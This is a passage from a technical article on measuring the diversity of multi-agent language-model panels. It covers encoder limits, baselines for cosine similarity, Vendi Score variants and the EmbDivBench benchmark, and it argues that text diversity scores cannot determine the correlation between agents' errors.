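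Cao then repeated the comparison on a large set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. When the two sentences in a pair were on different topics, the first was nearer to its own negation than to the second in 99.27% of cases, which is reasonable because a sentence and its negation share a topic. When people had rated the pair as nearly equivalent, the first was nearer to the second than to its own negation in 77.25% of cases. Encoders therefore usually placed close paraphrases nearer than negations, but they placed a negated sentence about as near to the original as a sentence with some important information changed or missing.

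*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes the closeness of a sentence and its negation to the way encoders learn the meaning of words from the words around them. "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" fit into much the same contexts, so their vectors are close. The effect can be stronger in a long sentence, where a negation changes a smaller share of the words. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a 44-word sentence about grants under a university affiliations programme. Adding "very well" to a copy of the sentence gave a cosine of 0.96 between the two. Then negating one of them raised the cosine to 0.98.

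Encoders can register a reversal of meaning. People usually reverse a sentence by changing a word or two and paraphrase it by changing most of the words, so comparing the two also compares a small edit with a large one. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) separated the effect of meaning from that of edit size by measuring word overlap, the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two texts together. Natural reversals had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements about 0.06. These reversals moved the vector less than the restatements did in all 180 comparisons. When Frias held the overlap equal, reversals moved it more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

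Encoders differed widely on the matched texts. The best two placed a paraphrase closer to the original than a reversal with equal overlap 79% to 90% of the time, depending on the encoder and the task. The encoder setting that Frias took from a working system did no better than chance. The test was small, with ten pairs for each combination of task, overlap and meaning, and one annotator labelled them all.

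Frias's result changes how to interpret the earlier ones. FOF-Bench also compares a small edit with a large one, so its 99.58% partly reflects the amount of rewording. When all the agents in a panel phrase their answers freely, agreeing pairs may share about as many words as disagreeing pairs. A good encoder may then place the disagreeing pairs slightly further apart. But adding personas to the prompts changes how much the wording overlaps across the whole panel, which can raise the panel's dispersion even if every agent keeps its conclusion.

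Many conclusions are numbers, which encoders also handle poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gives an investor a 20% stake and the other a 5% stake. An encoder passes if it places the right answer closer to the question than the wrong one. Across 13 encoders and 18 ways of writing the numbers, accuracy averaged 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Encoders built on large language models averaged 56% and smaller ones 51%. The best reached 74% on numbers such as 0.8, but accuracy on four-digit whole numbers was at chance.

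This test is harder than detecting a changed number, because the encoder must also place the number on the correct side of a limit. An encoder could produce a different vector when 20% becomes 5% and still fail the test. The low scores suggest that distances between vectors carry little reliable information about which number is right, even though the two answers may have different vectors.

### How the encoder decides the verdict on style

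Adeola's small encoder gave a mean cosine of 0.79 between versions of the same text in different styles, in a collection unrelated to FOF-Bench. Style can therefore move a vector when the content stays the same, but it does not always increase dispersion. In *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*, Icard, Zve and colleagues (2025) separated style from topic using two French books. Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* tells one story about a bus journey in dozens of styles, and Félix Fénéon's *Novels in Three Lines* reports many different events in one style. They took 73 texts from each book and had GPT-4o rewrite Queneau's in Fénéon's style and Fénéon's in Queneau's many styles, which gave them every combination of one or many topics with one or many styles.

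Icard and colleagues measured how far the texts in each group lay from the group's centre, using 12 encoders. Among texts on many topics, varying the style increased the spread with all 12, in both French and English. The texts about the bus journey are closer to a panel's, because they all have the same subject. For these texts, varying the style increased the spread with eight encoders in French but only five in English, and six encoders showed a statistically significant decrease in English. Topic had a larger effect than style with most encoders. Icard and colleagues compressed the vectors to two dimensions before measuring distances, which may have distorted some of the distances.

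Part of the variation comes from what each encoder was trained to do. On STEB, a benchmark of tasks such as matching texts by the same author, the semantic encoder Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 34.7 out of 100, while the best style encoder scored 50.8. Semantic encoders are therefore less useful for identifying style, but style may still affect the distances they produce.

Su and colleagues show how much the choice can matter. They took 826 essays by people and 826 by language models, matched by essay question, and computed the mean pairwise distance within each group:

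| Encoder | Human essays | Model essays |
|---|---|---|
| **Semantic** | 0.825 | 0.824 |
| **Style** | 0.348 | 0.089 |

The two groups appear equally diverse with the semantic encoder, but the human essays appear almost four times as diverse with the style encoder. Both rows use the same texts and formula, and both results can be correct because the encoders respond to different properties. Comparing 0.824 with 0.089 would be meaningless because each encoder has its own scale.

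The semantic result also needs care, because it could hide a difference in how people and models answer any single question. Both groups of essays answered the same many different questions, and much of the semantic distance within each group probably came from that variety of subjects. Mean pairwise distance does respond well to subject matter. In another test by Su and colleagues, it rose from 0.812 for news texts alone to 0.952 for a mixture of news, scientific abstracts, software discussions and video transcripts. Agents that all answer one question don't have this variety of subjects.

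### Why a raw cosine needs a baseline

Answers to the same question usually repeat its names, figures and vocabulary, so their vectors are close even when they disagree. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, give a formula that makes this effect exact. If all n vectors have length 1 and m is their average, then

mean pairwise cosine = (n‖m‖² − 1) / (n − 1)

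Anything the vectors have in common makes m longer and raises the mean cosine, including the shared question and a direction that some encoders give to nearly every text. Liu and Shu compared random pairs of comments from two political forums on Reddit. The mean cosine was 0.924 with DeBERTa, an encoder never trained to compare sentences, but 0.520 with BGE and 0.111 with mpnet, which were both trained to do so. A panel with a mean cosine of 0.92 would therefore be no more alike than random comments if measured with DeBERTa, but extremely alike if measured with mpnet.

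The shared part of the embeddings can be large for agents as well. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) tracks the average embedding of groups of agents over two months. The cosine similarity between consecutive time steps was about 0.96, but it fell to 0.36–0.39 after the researchers subtracted the overall mean vector.

Even two encoders trained to compare sentences can use very different scales. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared the cosines of six encoders with people's similarity ratings, which were on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average rating of 0.763 with one encoder and 0.189 with another. Tacheny corrected this by fitting a curve for each encoder that converts its cosines into expected human ratings. The curves make scores from different encoders comparable, but they never reverse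 an encoder's ordering of two pairs, so an altered copy with a higher cosine than a faithful rewrite will not score lower after the correction.

Text length alone can change embedding dispersion, so it needs its own baseline. Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 comments to different lengths. With DeBERTa, the mean cosine rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150 words, so the dispersion fell from 0.096 to 0.032. With BGE, the cosine rose from 0.452 to 0.612, while with mpnet it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. An instruction to answer briefly could make a panel look more diverse with some encoders, just as it can raise distinct-n.

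Subtracting a mean vector to remove what the responses share can introduce new errors. Liu and Shu re-examined 293 short stories from an experiment in which some writers had received an idea from an AI system. On the original vectors, stories written with one AI idea were more alike than stories written without help, with all three encoders tested. After Liu and Shu subtracted the mean and rescaled every vector to length 1, the AI-assisted stories appeared less alike with all three. Those stories had been closer to the mean, so subtracting it left them with short vectors, and the rescaling magnified small differences.

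Subtracting a small panel's own mean leaves vectors that add up to zero. If these vectors have equal lengths, their mean cosine for n agents is always −1/(n − 1). For three agents this is −0.5, whether their answers were close together or far apart. Liu and Shu recommend using measures that skip the rescaling, such as each text's squared distance from the centre of its group, and computing them among texts of similar length.

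A more useful baseline for a panel is a set of repeated runs of one plain prompt on the same question, with the same encoder and similar response lengths. If the plain runs have a dispersion of 0.06 and a panel with personas has 0.09, the personas probably account for the extra 0.03. This comparison removes the effect of the question but does not show whether the personas changed the agents' wording, arguments or conclusions.

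*The Proxy Presumption* suggests a baseline that could in principle isolate one property. A language model rewrites each text to remove that property while keeping the topic, and the researcher subtracts the rewritten text's score from the original's. For a panel of agents, the model would have to identify and remove each agent's conclusion. A developer who can reliably identify the conclusions can compare them directly instead.

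## The Vendi Score and other effective-number counts

A mean pairwise distance of 0.112 is hard to interpret without knowing what distances the encoder usually produces. The Vendi Score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different responses. Three agents score 1 if their responses are identical and 3 if the responses have nothing in common. A score of 1.4 still depends on how the developer measures similarity, and other formulas can give a different effective number from the same similarities.

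### From species to similarities

Effective-number counts come from ecology. A wood with 90 oaks and 10 birches has as many species as a wood with 50 of each, but it is less diverse. To measure this difference, ecologists compute the Shannon entropy of the species' shares, −Σ p log p, and take its exponential to get the effective number of species. This is 2 for the evenly mixed wood and 1.38 for the wood dominated by oaks. Taking the exponential makes the measure behave like a count. Going from eight equally common species to sixteen doubles the effective number, but raises the entropy only from 3 to 4 bits.

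This formula works only for items that someone has already sorted into species. To avoid the sorting, Friedman and Dieng (2023), in *The Vendi Score*, replaced the species' shares with numbers computed from the similarity of every pair of items. For a panel of n agents, the computation has six steps:

1. Choose a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two responses, with 1 for identical ones.
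2. Fill an n × n matrix K with the similarities of all pairs. The diagonal consists of ones, because every response is identical to itself.
3. Divide every entry by n.
4. Find the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of the divided matrix. They add up to 1, and each is the weight of one independent pattern of similarity among the responses.
5. Compute the entropy of the eigenvalues, −Σ λ log λ, counting 0 log 0 as 0.
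6. Take the exponential of the entropy.

If all the responses are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the others are 0, and the score is 1. If every pair has a similarity of 0, each eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n.

The kernel must not have negative eigenvalues, because negative numbers have no real logarithm. Cosine similarity always meets this condition, but a set of yes-or-no judgements may not. If a judge decides that agents 1 and 2 agree and agents 2 and 3 agree, but agents 1 and 3 do not, one eigenvalue is −0.14 and the score is undefined.

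### Several effective numbers for the same three agents

*Representational Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Committees* (Patel, 2026) reports an average pairwise cosine of 0.888 for a panel of three agents. Suppose every pair has exactly this cosine. Each row of K then adds up to 1 + 2 × 0.888 = 2.776, which is the largest eigenvalue of K and corresponds to what the three responses have in common. The other two eigenvalues are each 1 − 0.888 = 0.112 and correspond to the differences between the responses. Dividing the eigenvalues by n = 3 gives 0.925, 0.037 and 0.037. Their entropy is 0.317, so the Vendi Score is e^0.317, or about 1.37.

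Patel instead reports an effective rank, which averages 2.17 for these agents. Roy and Vetterli introduced this measure for signal processing in *The Effective Rank* (2007). Like the Vendi Score, it is the exponential of an entropy, but it uses a matrix's singular values divided by their sum. Patel computes it for the embedding matrix, which has one agent's vector in each row. If the vectors have length 1, the singular values of that matrix are the square roots of the eigenvalues of K. In the example, they are 1.666, 0.335 and 0.335. Dividing them by their sum gives 0.713, 0.143 and 0.143, so the effective rank is 2.22.

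Both calculations use the same three vectors, but the square roots give more weight to the small differences between the agents, so the effective rank is higher. The two results are easy to confuse because, as Friedman and Dieng point out, the Vendi Score is itself the effective rank of K, rather than of the embedding matrix. A developer who saw only the Vendi Score of 1.37 might conclude that two of the three agents were nearly redundant, while one who saw only the effective rank of 2.22 might keep two agents.

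The Vendi Score also has an adjustable setting, the order q. Pasarkar and Dieng (2023), in *Cousins Of The Vendi Score*, define

VS_q = (λ₁^q + λ₂^q + … + λₙ^q)^(1/(1 − q))

with the sum running over the non-zero eigenvalues. The ordinary Vendi Score is the limit as q approaches 1. A low order gives more weight to rare items and a high order gives more weight to common ones. In one of their demonstrations, a collection contained four kinds of coloured shape, some of them very rare. The ordinary score was about 3, while scores of lower order came closer to 4. Pasarkar and Dieng recommend orders between 0.1 and 0.5 for measuring diversity and an infinite order for detecting duplicates. For the three agents, the choice of order can move the result across almost the whole range from 1 to 3:

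| Measure | Effective number |
|---|---|
| **Vendi Score, order 0** | 3.00 |
| **Vendi Score, order 0.1** | 2.68 |
| **Effective rank of the embedding matrix** | 2.22 |
| **Vendi Score, order 0.5** | 1.82 |
| **Vendi Score, order 1 (the usual one)** | 1.37 |
| **Vendi Score, order 2** | 1.16 |
| **Vendi Score, infinite order** | 1.08 |

When all the cosines equal c, the infinite-order score is n/(1 + (n − 1)c). *Odds Law* uses the same formula for the effective number of independent voters, but with the average correctness correlation in place of the cosine. A cosine of 0.888 between responses does not mean that the agents' records of right and wrong answers have a correlation of 0.888, so the panel may be equivalent to more or fewer than 1.08 independent voters.

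The number of agents also affects the score. Ten agents with pairwise cosines of 0.888 have a Vendi Score of 1.73, although each pair is as similar as in the panel of three. Developers should therefore compare panels of the same size.

### What the count adds to an average distance

Unlike mean pairwise distance, the Vendi Score depends on how the similarities are arranged. Suppose that in one panel of four agents, every two responses have a cosine similarity of 0.8. In another panel of four, the responses form two pairs of duplicates, with a cosine similarity of 0.7 between responses from different pairs. The mean pairwise distance is 0.2 in both panels, but the Vendi Score is 1.80 for the first and 1.53 for the second.

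Friedman and Dieng found that one program for proposing new molecules was among the most diverse by average dissimilarity but the least diverse by the Vendi Score. The two measures disagreed because the program's output contained clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules that were very different from the rest. The Vendi Score is therefore better than average dissimilarity at detecting a panel in which several agents repeat one response and another writes something unusual.

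The Vendi Score can also fall when items become more different. In *Measuring Diversity*, Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) placed three items on a circle and measured similarity by cosine. When they moved one item further from both others, the score fell from 1.941 to 1.916. This happened because the two outer items were already more than a right angle apart, and a strongly negative cosine lowers the score just as a strongly positive one does. Embeddings of responses to the same question rarely point in such different directions, so this reversal should seldom affect a panel.

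*Geometric Kernel Diversity* (2026) reports reversals with a kernel that never takes negative values, so the problem can occur without opposite vectors. In another of its examples, replacing a duplicate with a different item lowered both the Vendi Score and mean pairwise distance, although by the paper's rule any such replacement should increase diversity. These small constructed examples do not show how often real panels would be affected, but they make it risky to choose between two panels based on a difference such as 1.37 versus 1.35.

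### The kernel decides what the score counts

Friedman and Dieng present the free choice of kernel as an advantage because it lets users specify the kind of diversity they want. They also warn that an overly sensitive kernel makes every set look diverse and that random noise can score highly.

Friedman and Dieng tested the Vendi Score on image captions with a word-based kernel, which compared how often sequences of one to four words occurred in each pair of captions. Five captions that different people had written for the same photograph scored 4.88 out of 5 on average, while five that a model produced with a standard search method scored about 3. Friedman and Dieng interpret 4.88 as almost complete dissimilarity, but much of what the score counted was different ways to describe the same scene.

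The table below applies the same kernel to the two bat-and-ball panels, sets P and N. The alternative kernel gives 1 to a pair with the same conclusion and 0 to any other pair.

| Kernel | Set P: one conclusion, three wordings | Set N: three conclusions, one wording |
|---|---|---|
| **Overlap of word sequences** | 3.00 | 2.57 |
| **Same conclusion** | 1.00 | 3.00 |

With the word-based kernel, the Vendi Score ranks the panels in the same order as distinct-n and self-BLEU did, but changing only the kernel reverses the ranking.

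A Vendi Score computed from embeddings has the weaknesses of its encoder. At the mean cosines from Adeola's small encoder before fine-tuning, adding a copy with one altered fact to an original text would raise the score from 1 to 1.03, while adding a faithful rewrite would raise it to 1.34. The score also varies with the encoder. At the mean cosines that Liu and Shu measured between random Reddit comments, three comments would score 1.27 with DeBERTa, 2.34 with BGE and 2.96 with mpnet.

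A score's name often does not reveal its kernel. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) lists a Vendi Score among its semantic metrics but computes it from the overlap of word sequences. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) uses the name K* for a Vendi Score with a cosine kernel. Anyone comparing published scores needs to know the kernel and, for embeddings, the encoder.

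*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) takes two useful precautions. It compares systems only under the same encoder, and it computes a separate score for each context before averaging. Without the separate scores, a panel's result would partly reflect how different the questions were from one another.

Rankings can be more stable than the scores. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) recomputed its Vendi Scores for one model's ideas with five encoders, and the same debate method came first every time. The result is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one encoder, but all five could share a weakness, such as poor sensitivity to numbers or a strong response to wording.

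### A kernel that compares conclusions

With the same-conclusion kernel, the Vendi Score becomes the ecologists' formula again, with answers in place of species. Pasarkar and Dieng prove that when items are either identical or completely dissimilar, the non-zero eigenvalues are the shares of items in each group of identical items. If two of three agents agree, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the score is 1.89. At order q = 0, the score is the number of different answers, and at infinite order it is 1 divided by the share of the most common answer.

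This kernel removes the effect of wording if the developer can identify each agent's conclusion, but a small panel still gives a rough estimate. Suppose a model gives one answer in 70% of runs and another in 30%. A panel of three runs is unanimous 37% of the time, and then it scores 1. Otherwise it scores 1.89, so the average score is 1.56. *Vendi Information Gain* (Nguyen and Dieng, 2025) describes a version of the score that uses known probabilities. Here that version gives 1.84, the value the score approaches as the panel grows.

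Some kernels fall between an exact match and an embedding cosine. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) builds one from a program's estimates of whether one answer implies another. An earlier measure, semantic entropy, groups answers by meaning and treats all groups as equally different. The paper objects that this puts "apple" as far from "granny smith" as from "house", and its kernel allows partial similarity. Partial similarity suits open-ended answers but may not suit a vote, where $96 and $100 count as different answers even though they are close.

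Nikitin and colleagues also interpret the result differently. They use the entropy from step 5, without the exponential, to measure how uncertain a model is. A high value means the model's answers to a question vary widely in meaning, which they take as a warning that the answer may be wrong. A developer who wants a diverse panel might welcome the same value. Both interpretations can be reasonable, because disagreement gives a vote the chance to correct an error, but if the question has only one right answer, it also shows that at least some of the agents are wrong.

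The Vendi Score cannot show which agents are right. With the same-conclusion kernel, the jacket panel, which voted three to one for the wrong price of $96, scores 1.75. It would also score 1.75 if three agents had given the correct price of $100 and one had answered $96. A unanimous panel scores 1 whether its answer is right or wrong.

### EmbDivBench: 21 measures on the same embeddings

Other formulas also turn a set of embeddings into a diversity score. In October 2026, the group behind the emb-diversity tool published a benchmark of 21 of them, called EmbDivBench. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, divide diversity into three components:

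- Variety is the number of categories in a dataset.
- Balance is how evenly the items are spread over the categories.
- Disparity is how different the categories are from one another.

For each component, Su and colleagues built sequences of five datasets in which only that component increased. Each dataset contained 10,000 items, either simulated points or Wikipedia sentences categorized by article topic. In the variety test, for example, the number of topics rose from 10 to 50. They then checked whether each measure put the five datasets in the right order, using a rank correlation that is 1 for a perfect match.

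The Vendi Score ordered the simulated datasets perfectly on all three components. On the Wikipedia sentences, its average correlation was 0.77, compared with 0.88 for the best measure, Graph Entropy. Two other measures had slightly higher averages than the Vendi Score on this text, but they were less reliable on the simulated data. Mean pairwise distance did well on the simulated points, but its average correlation fell by about half on the Wikipedia sentences. Mean pairwise distance was weak on variety and balance with the main encoder, MiniLM, but reasonable on both with Qwen3.

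Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance. For users with no particular component in mind, they recommend Graph Entropy first and the Vendi Score second. This is good evidence for choosing a measure of topic diversity in a large collection. Applying it to a panel of agents takes more care, because the panel gives only a few responses, all on one topic, and the relevant categories are the conclusions those responses reach.

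A recommendation to use Graph Entropy can transfer poorly to small groups. For each item, the measure divides the distances to all the other items by their sum and computes the entropy of the resulting shares. It then adds up these entropies. Dividing by the sum removes the overall scale of the distances, so three agents at equal distances from one another always score 3 × log 2, or about 2.08, whether those distances are 0.01 or 0.9. The Vendi Score distinguishes these groups, so it is the better choice of the two for a small group.

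Su and colleagues also repeated the Wikipedia test with an encoder trained to recognise writing style. As they expected, the measures could not capture semantic diversity from its vectors. A better formula cannot restore information that the encoder left out. If an encoder gives almost the same vector to "the ball costs 5 cents" and "the ball costs 10 cents", all 21 measures get almost the same input for both answers.

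## Why a text score cannot determine correctness correlation

A text score cannot determine correctness correlation (phi), although a better encoder or formula might reduce some of the faults described so far. Even a score that compared responses perfectly would not use the answer key. It would also measure variation within each question, whereas phi depends on how agents' errors coincide across questions.

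### The same responses under two answer keys

Suppose agents A and B each answer four multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and there are two possible answer keys:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | a | a | a | a |
| **Agent B** | a | a | b | b |
| **Key 1** | a | a | c | c |
| **Key 2** | a | c | a | b |

Under key 1, both agents are right on questions 1 and 2 and wrong on questions 3 and 4, so phi is 1. Under key 2, both are right on question 1 and wrong on question 2, only A is right on question 3, and only B is right on question 4, so phi is 0. Each agent is right half the time under either key.

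The responses are the same in both cases, so any score computed from them alone is also the same. This applies to distinct-n, embedding dispersion, and even a Vendi Score that compares only conclusions, so removing the effect of wording does not solve the problem. The agents disagree on questions 3 and 4, and only the answer key shows whether one of them is right or both are wrong.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, works out what someone without the answer key can rule out. If a program labels ten items "a" or "b", there are 286 possible combinations of how many items are truly "a" and how many of each kind the program gets right. Knowing that it labeled four items "a" and six "b" reduces these to 35, but they range from every label being wrong to every label being right. *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*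 (2023) explains that, in general, one can check without the answer key whether an evaluation is consistent with the agents' answers, but not whether it is true.

A developer could ask another language model to judge which answers are right. But whenever the judge shared an error with the agents, it would mark their wrong answer as correct.

### Variation within a question and across questions

Developers usually compute a text score for the responses to each question and then average the scores. Correctness correlation is not an average of per-question scores. For the model that was right in 95% of runs on half the questions and in 45% of runs on the other half, two runs have a correlation of 0 within either half, because the questions in each half are equally hard. Over all the questions, the correlation is 0.30. An averaged text score cannot rise in this way, because its value over all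 the questions always lies between its values for the two halves.

Let θ_A be agent A's chance of being right on a given question and θ_B be agent B's. The covariance between their records of right and wrong answers has two parts:

covariance of the records = average covariance within a question + covariance of θ_A and θ_B across questions

If the agents run separately, the part within questions is zero, and phi depends entirely on whether they find the same questions hard. For repeated runs of one prompt, θ_A and θ_B are the same, so the correlation is Var(θ) / (s(1 − s)), where s is the average accuracy (Bay and Yearick, 2026, *When More Sampling Hurts*). In logs of two Llama 3 models solving mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick found correlations between 0.41 and 0.61 across problems. In a separate log from a smaller model, the correlation within a problem was about 0.0007.

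Giving agents different prompts can in principle make their failures less correlated. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) describes a model by Littlewood and Miller in which each way of designing a program has its own chance of failure on each input. If two designs have trouble with different inputs, the covariance of these chances can be negative. Suppose agent B were right 45% of the time on A's easier half and 95% of the time on A's harder half. Phi would then be −0.30, and each agent's average accuracy would still be 70%. A developer who assigns personas hopes for a change in this direction.

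Variation within a question can also grow without affecting the shared error. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, had 15 open models estimate quantities that are hard to look up, and measured each error in orders of magnitude. They split the error into three parts:

error = the model's overall bias + its additional average error on the question + the deviation of the single run

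Averaging several runs reduces only the last part of the error. The deviations of agents in the same team were almost uncorrelated, with correlations between −0.010 and 0.032. But across questions, the errors of two runs of the same model had a correlation of 0.906. The error of a team of thirty was a median of 1.7% lower than a single agent's. If the runs had shared no bias on any question, it would have been 74% to 79% lower.

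Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature of four of the models from 0.4 to 1.0. The typical spread of answers within a team of ten rose from 0.100 to 0.438 orders of magnitude, while the team's error changed by −0.005, with an interval from −0.024 to 0.013. The agents reached more varied conclusions, but their average was about as wrong as before. The models were fairly small and did not use extended reasoning, so the size of the effect may differ in stronger models.

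A measured correlation also depends on the choice of questions and the baseline for independence. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) re-examined two leaderboards and adjusted for how hard each question was. After the adjustment, the correlations between models shrank sharply, and some became slightly negative. The adjusted correlation helps show whether models have more in common than finding the same questions hard. For a majority vote, though, the unadjusted correlation is more relevant, because a vote fails on hard questions whatever makes them hard.

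Two constructed panels show how poorly a text score can predict phi. In the first, a single run answers yes-or-no questions with 70% accuracy, and three agents report its answers in wordings that share no two-word sequence. In the second, each agent writes either "the answer is yes" or "the answer is no" and has a 70% chance of being right on each question, independently of the others.

| | Varied wording, same errors | One template, independent errors |
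|---|---|---|
| **Average distinct-2** | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| **Average self-BLEU-2** | 0.00 | 0.94 |
| **Phi between two agents** | 1 | 0 |
| **Accuracy of the majority vote** | 70% | 78.4% |

Both text diversity scores are much higher for the first panel, although its vote is no better than a single run. A longer template would lower the second panel's scores further without changing its vote.

### Splitting embedding distance by conclusion

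If a developer can identify each agent's conclusion, a standard formula divides the spread of the embeddings into variation between conclusions and variation within them. Let m be the average of all the embeddings. For each conclusion g, let p_g be the share of agents that reached it, m_g the average of their embeddings and V_g their mean squared distance from m_g. Then

mean squared distance from m = Σ p_g‖m_g − m‖² + Σ p_g V_g

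The first sum is the part of the total that comes from differences between conclusions, and the second is the part that comes from differences within them. If all n embeddings have length 1, the mean pairwise cosine distance is n/(n − 1) times the total.

When all the agents reach the same conclusion, there is only one group, so the diversity between conclusions is zero and all the measured diversity comes from wording or argument.

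In the jacket panel, three agents answered $96 and one gave the correct price of $100. Suppose again that the question accounts for 0.90 of each vector's squared length, the wording for 0.08 and the conclusion for 0.02, and that all four wordings are unrelated. The part within conclusions is 0.0400 and the part between them is 0.0275, which gives a mean pairwise distance of 0.090. If the fourth agent changed its answer to $96 but kept its wording, the distance would fall only to 0.080.

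Even the part of the score that comes from distance between groups with different conclusions partly reflects wording, because the agent that answered $100 also phrased its response differently. In this example, wording contributes 0.0200 of the 0.0275 and the difference in price only 0.0075. A large distance between these groups therefore does not show that the encoder represents the conclusions well.

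The Vendi Score separates more cleanly into diversity between and within conclusions if the kernel gives a similarity of 0 to any two responses with different conclusions. Friedman and Dieng prove that the score then equals the effective number of conclusions multiplied by a weighted geometric mean of the scores within each group of responses that share a conclusion. The jacket panel's effective number of conclusions is 1.75. If the three $96 responses had nothing in common, the within-group factor would be 2.28 and the score would be 4, whereas if they were identical, the score would stay at 1.75. Reporting the two factors separately would show how much of the diversity came from the conclusions.

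Even variation between conclusions is not the same as variation in errors. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, distinguishes the spread of a group's estimates from weak correlation between its members' errors. For numerical estimates, the two come apart because of an identity:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the agents − variance of their estimates

Suppose three agents estimate the jacket's $100 price at $96 each, while another three estimate $90, $96 and $102. Both groups average $96, so the squared error of each average is 16. The second group's variance is 24 higher than the first's (24 versus 0), but its agents' average squared error is also 24 higher (40 versus 16). Douven also cites forecasting data in which a greater spread went with a larger collective error.

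Scattered wrong answers can still help a vote in a way that phi does not measure. Bay and Yearick examined 256 attempts by a small Llama model at each of 500 mathematics problems. The model was right in more than half of its attempts on only 20% of the problems, but its most common answer was right on 45%. On many problems the wrong answers were scattered, so the right one could win with less than half the votes.

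### What agreement and disagreement establish

Some conclusions do follow from the responses alone. For example, if two agents give word-for-word identical responses to the same question, they are either both right or both wrong, even if nobody knows which.

Agents that often write identical responses must therefore have closely related errors. Suppose two agents are each right with probability p and give identical responses on a share f of the questions. They can differ in correctness only on the remaining questions, so

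phi ≥ 1 − (1 − f) / (2p(1 − p))

If two agents are each right 70% of the time and give identical responses to 90% of the questions, the correlation between their correctness (phi) is at least 0.76. A developer who has an estimate of accuracy can therefore use extremely low text diversity to show that the agents' errors are strongly correlated. High text diversity does not put an upper limit on phi, because agents that word their responses completely differently can still be right and wrong on the same questions, which gives a phi of 1.

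Disagreement limits how often the agents can both be right. If each question has only one right answer and two agents disagree on 30 of 100 questions, both can be right on at most 70. Their average accuracy is at most 85%, since at least one of them is wrong on each of the 30. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (Kim, 2026) gives the identity behind this limit: the average error rate equals the double-fault rate plus half the share of questions on which exactly one agent is right. Full agreement sets no such limit because, as Corrada-Emmanuel points out, agents that always agree could be right on every question or on none.

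Phi also requires the agents' accuracies. Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, writes it in terms of the two accuracies, p and q, and the share c of questions on which both agents are right:

phi = (c − pq) / √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

When two agents disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree on a share d of the questions, the share both answer correctly is therefore c = (p + q − d)/2, where p and q are their accuracies. The disagreement rate thus determines phi once the accuracies are known, but the same rate gives a different phi at different accuracies. When two equally accurate agents disagree on 20% of the questions, phi is 0.52 if each is right 70% of the time, 0.22 at 85% and −0.11 at 90%.

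When questions have more than two answer options, knowing how often two agents disagree and how accurate each one is may not be enough to determine phi, the correlation between their correctness, because agents that disagree can both be wrong. If two agents are each right 70% of the time and disagree on 20% of the questions, phi can range from 0.52, if one of them is right whenever they disagree, to 1, if both are wrong whenever they disagree.

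Unequal accuracies also restrict the values phi can take. Ali notes that two agents cannot both be right more often than the less accurate one is. If their accuracies are 90% and 60%, phi can be at most 0.41, even if the weaker agent succeeds only where the stronger one does. A low phi may therefore partly reflect a gap in accuracy.

### When a score could still predict shared errors

A text diversity score can help predict how correlated agents' errors are, even though it does not determine the correlation. Agents that solve a problem by different methods will usually write different words, and they may also fail on different problems. If the two go together often enough, panels with higher text scores will tend to have less correlated errors. The counterexamples above show only that this relationship is not guaranteed.

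*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, which introduced the label-free score K*, offers a theory of why such a relationship might exist. It treats a panel as K separate sources of evidence, where α is the chance that a new source supplies evidence the others missed. Under the theory's assumptions, at most (1 − α)^K of the original uncertainty remains. Two sources with an α of 0.5 leave at most 25% of the uncertainty, while four sources with an α of 0.1 may leave up to 66%. K* estimates the number of sources from the agents' outputs, but whether a source supplies missing evidence depends on the right answer. The theory therefore supports using a text score only if α stays reasonably high as the texts become more varied.

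There is evidence that text can carry information about shared errors. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by how well their texts compressed together. Pairs whose texts had less shared structure shared fewer errors on other tests, although embedding distance alone did not predict shared errors. The study mostly compared different models, and training affects both how a model writes and where it fails, which could explain the link. Agents built on one model share that training, so their texts differ because of prompts, tools, sampling settings and chance.

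A text score can predict shared errors among such agents only if differences in wording accompany differences in reasoning, and agents that reason differently fail on different questions. The jacket panel does not meet the second condition, because two of its agents used different calculations and reached the same wrong price. Any direct effect of the prompts on wording must also be small, or similar in all the panels being compared.

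Experiments with computer programs suggest that different programs often fail on the same inputs. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and tested which inputs each program failed on. Programs from different models varied more in structure than programs from one model, and their failures overlapped less, which supports the idea that structural diversity and failure diversity can rise together. But majority votes among five programs achieved only 44% of the reliability gain expected if failures were independent, and less than 30% when one model had written all five. The choice of model affected the gain much more than the prompting strategy did.

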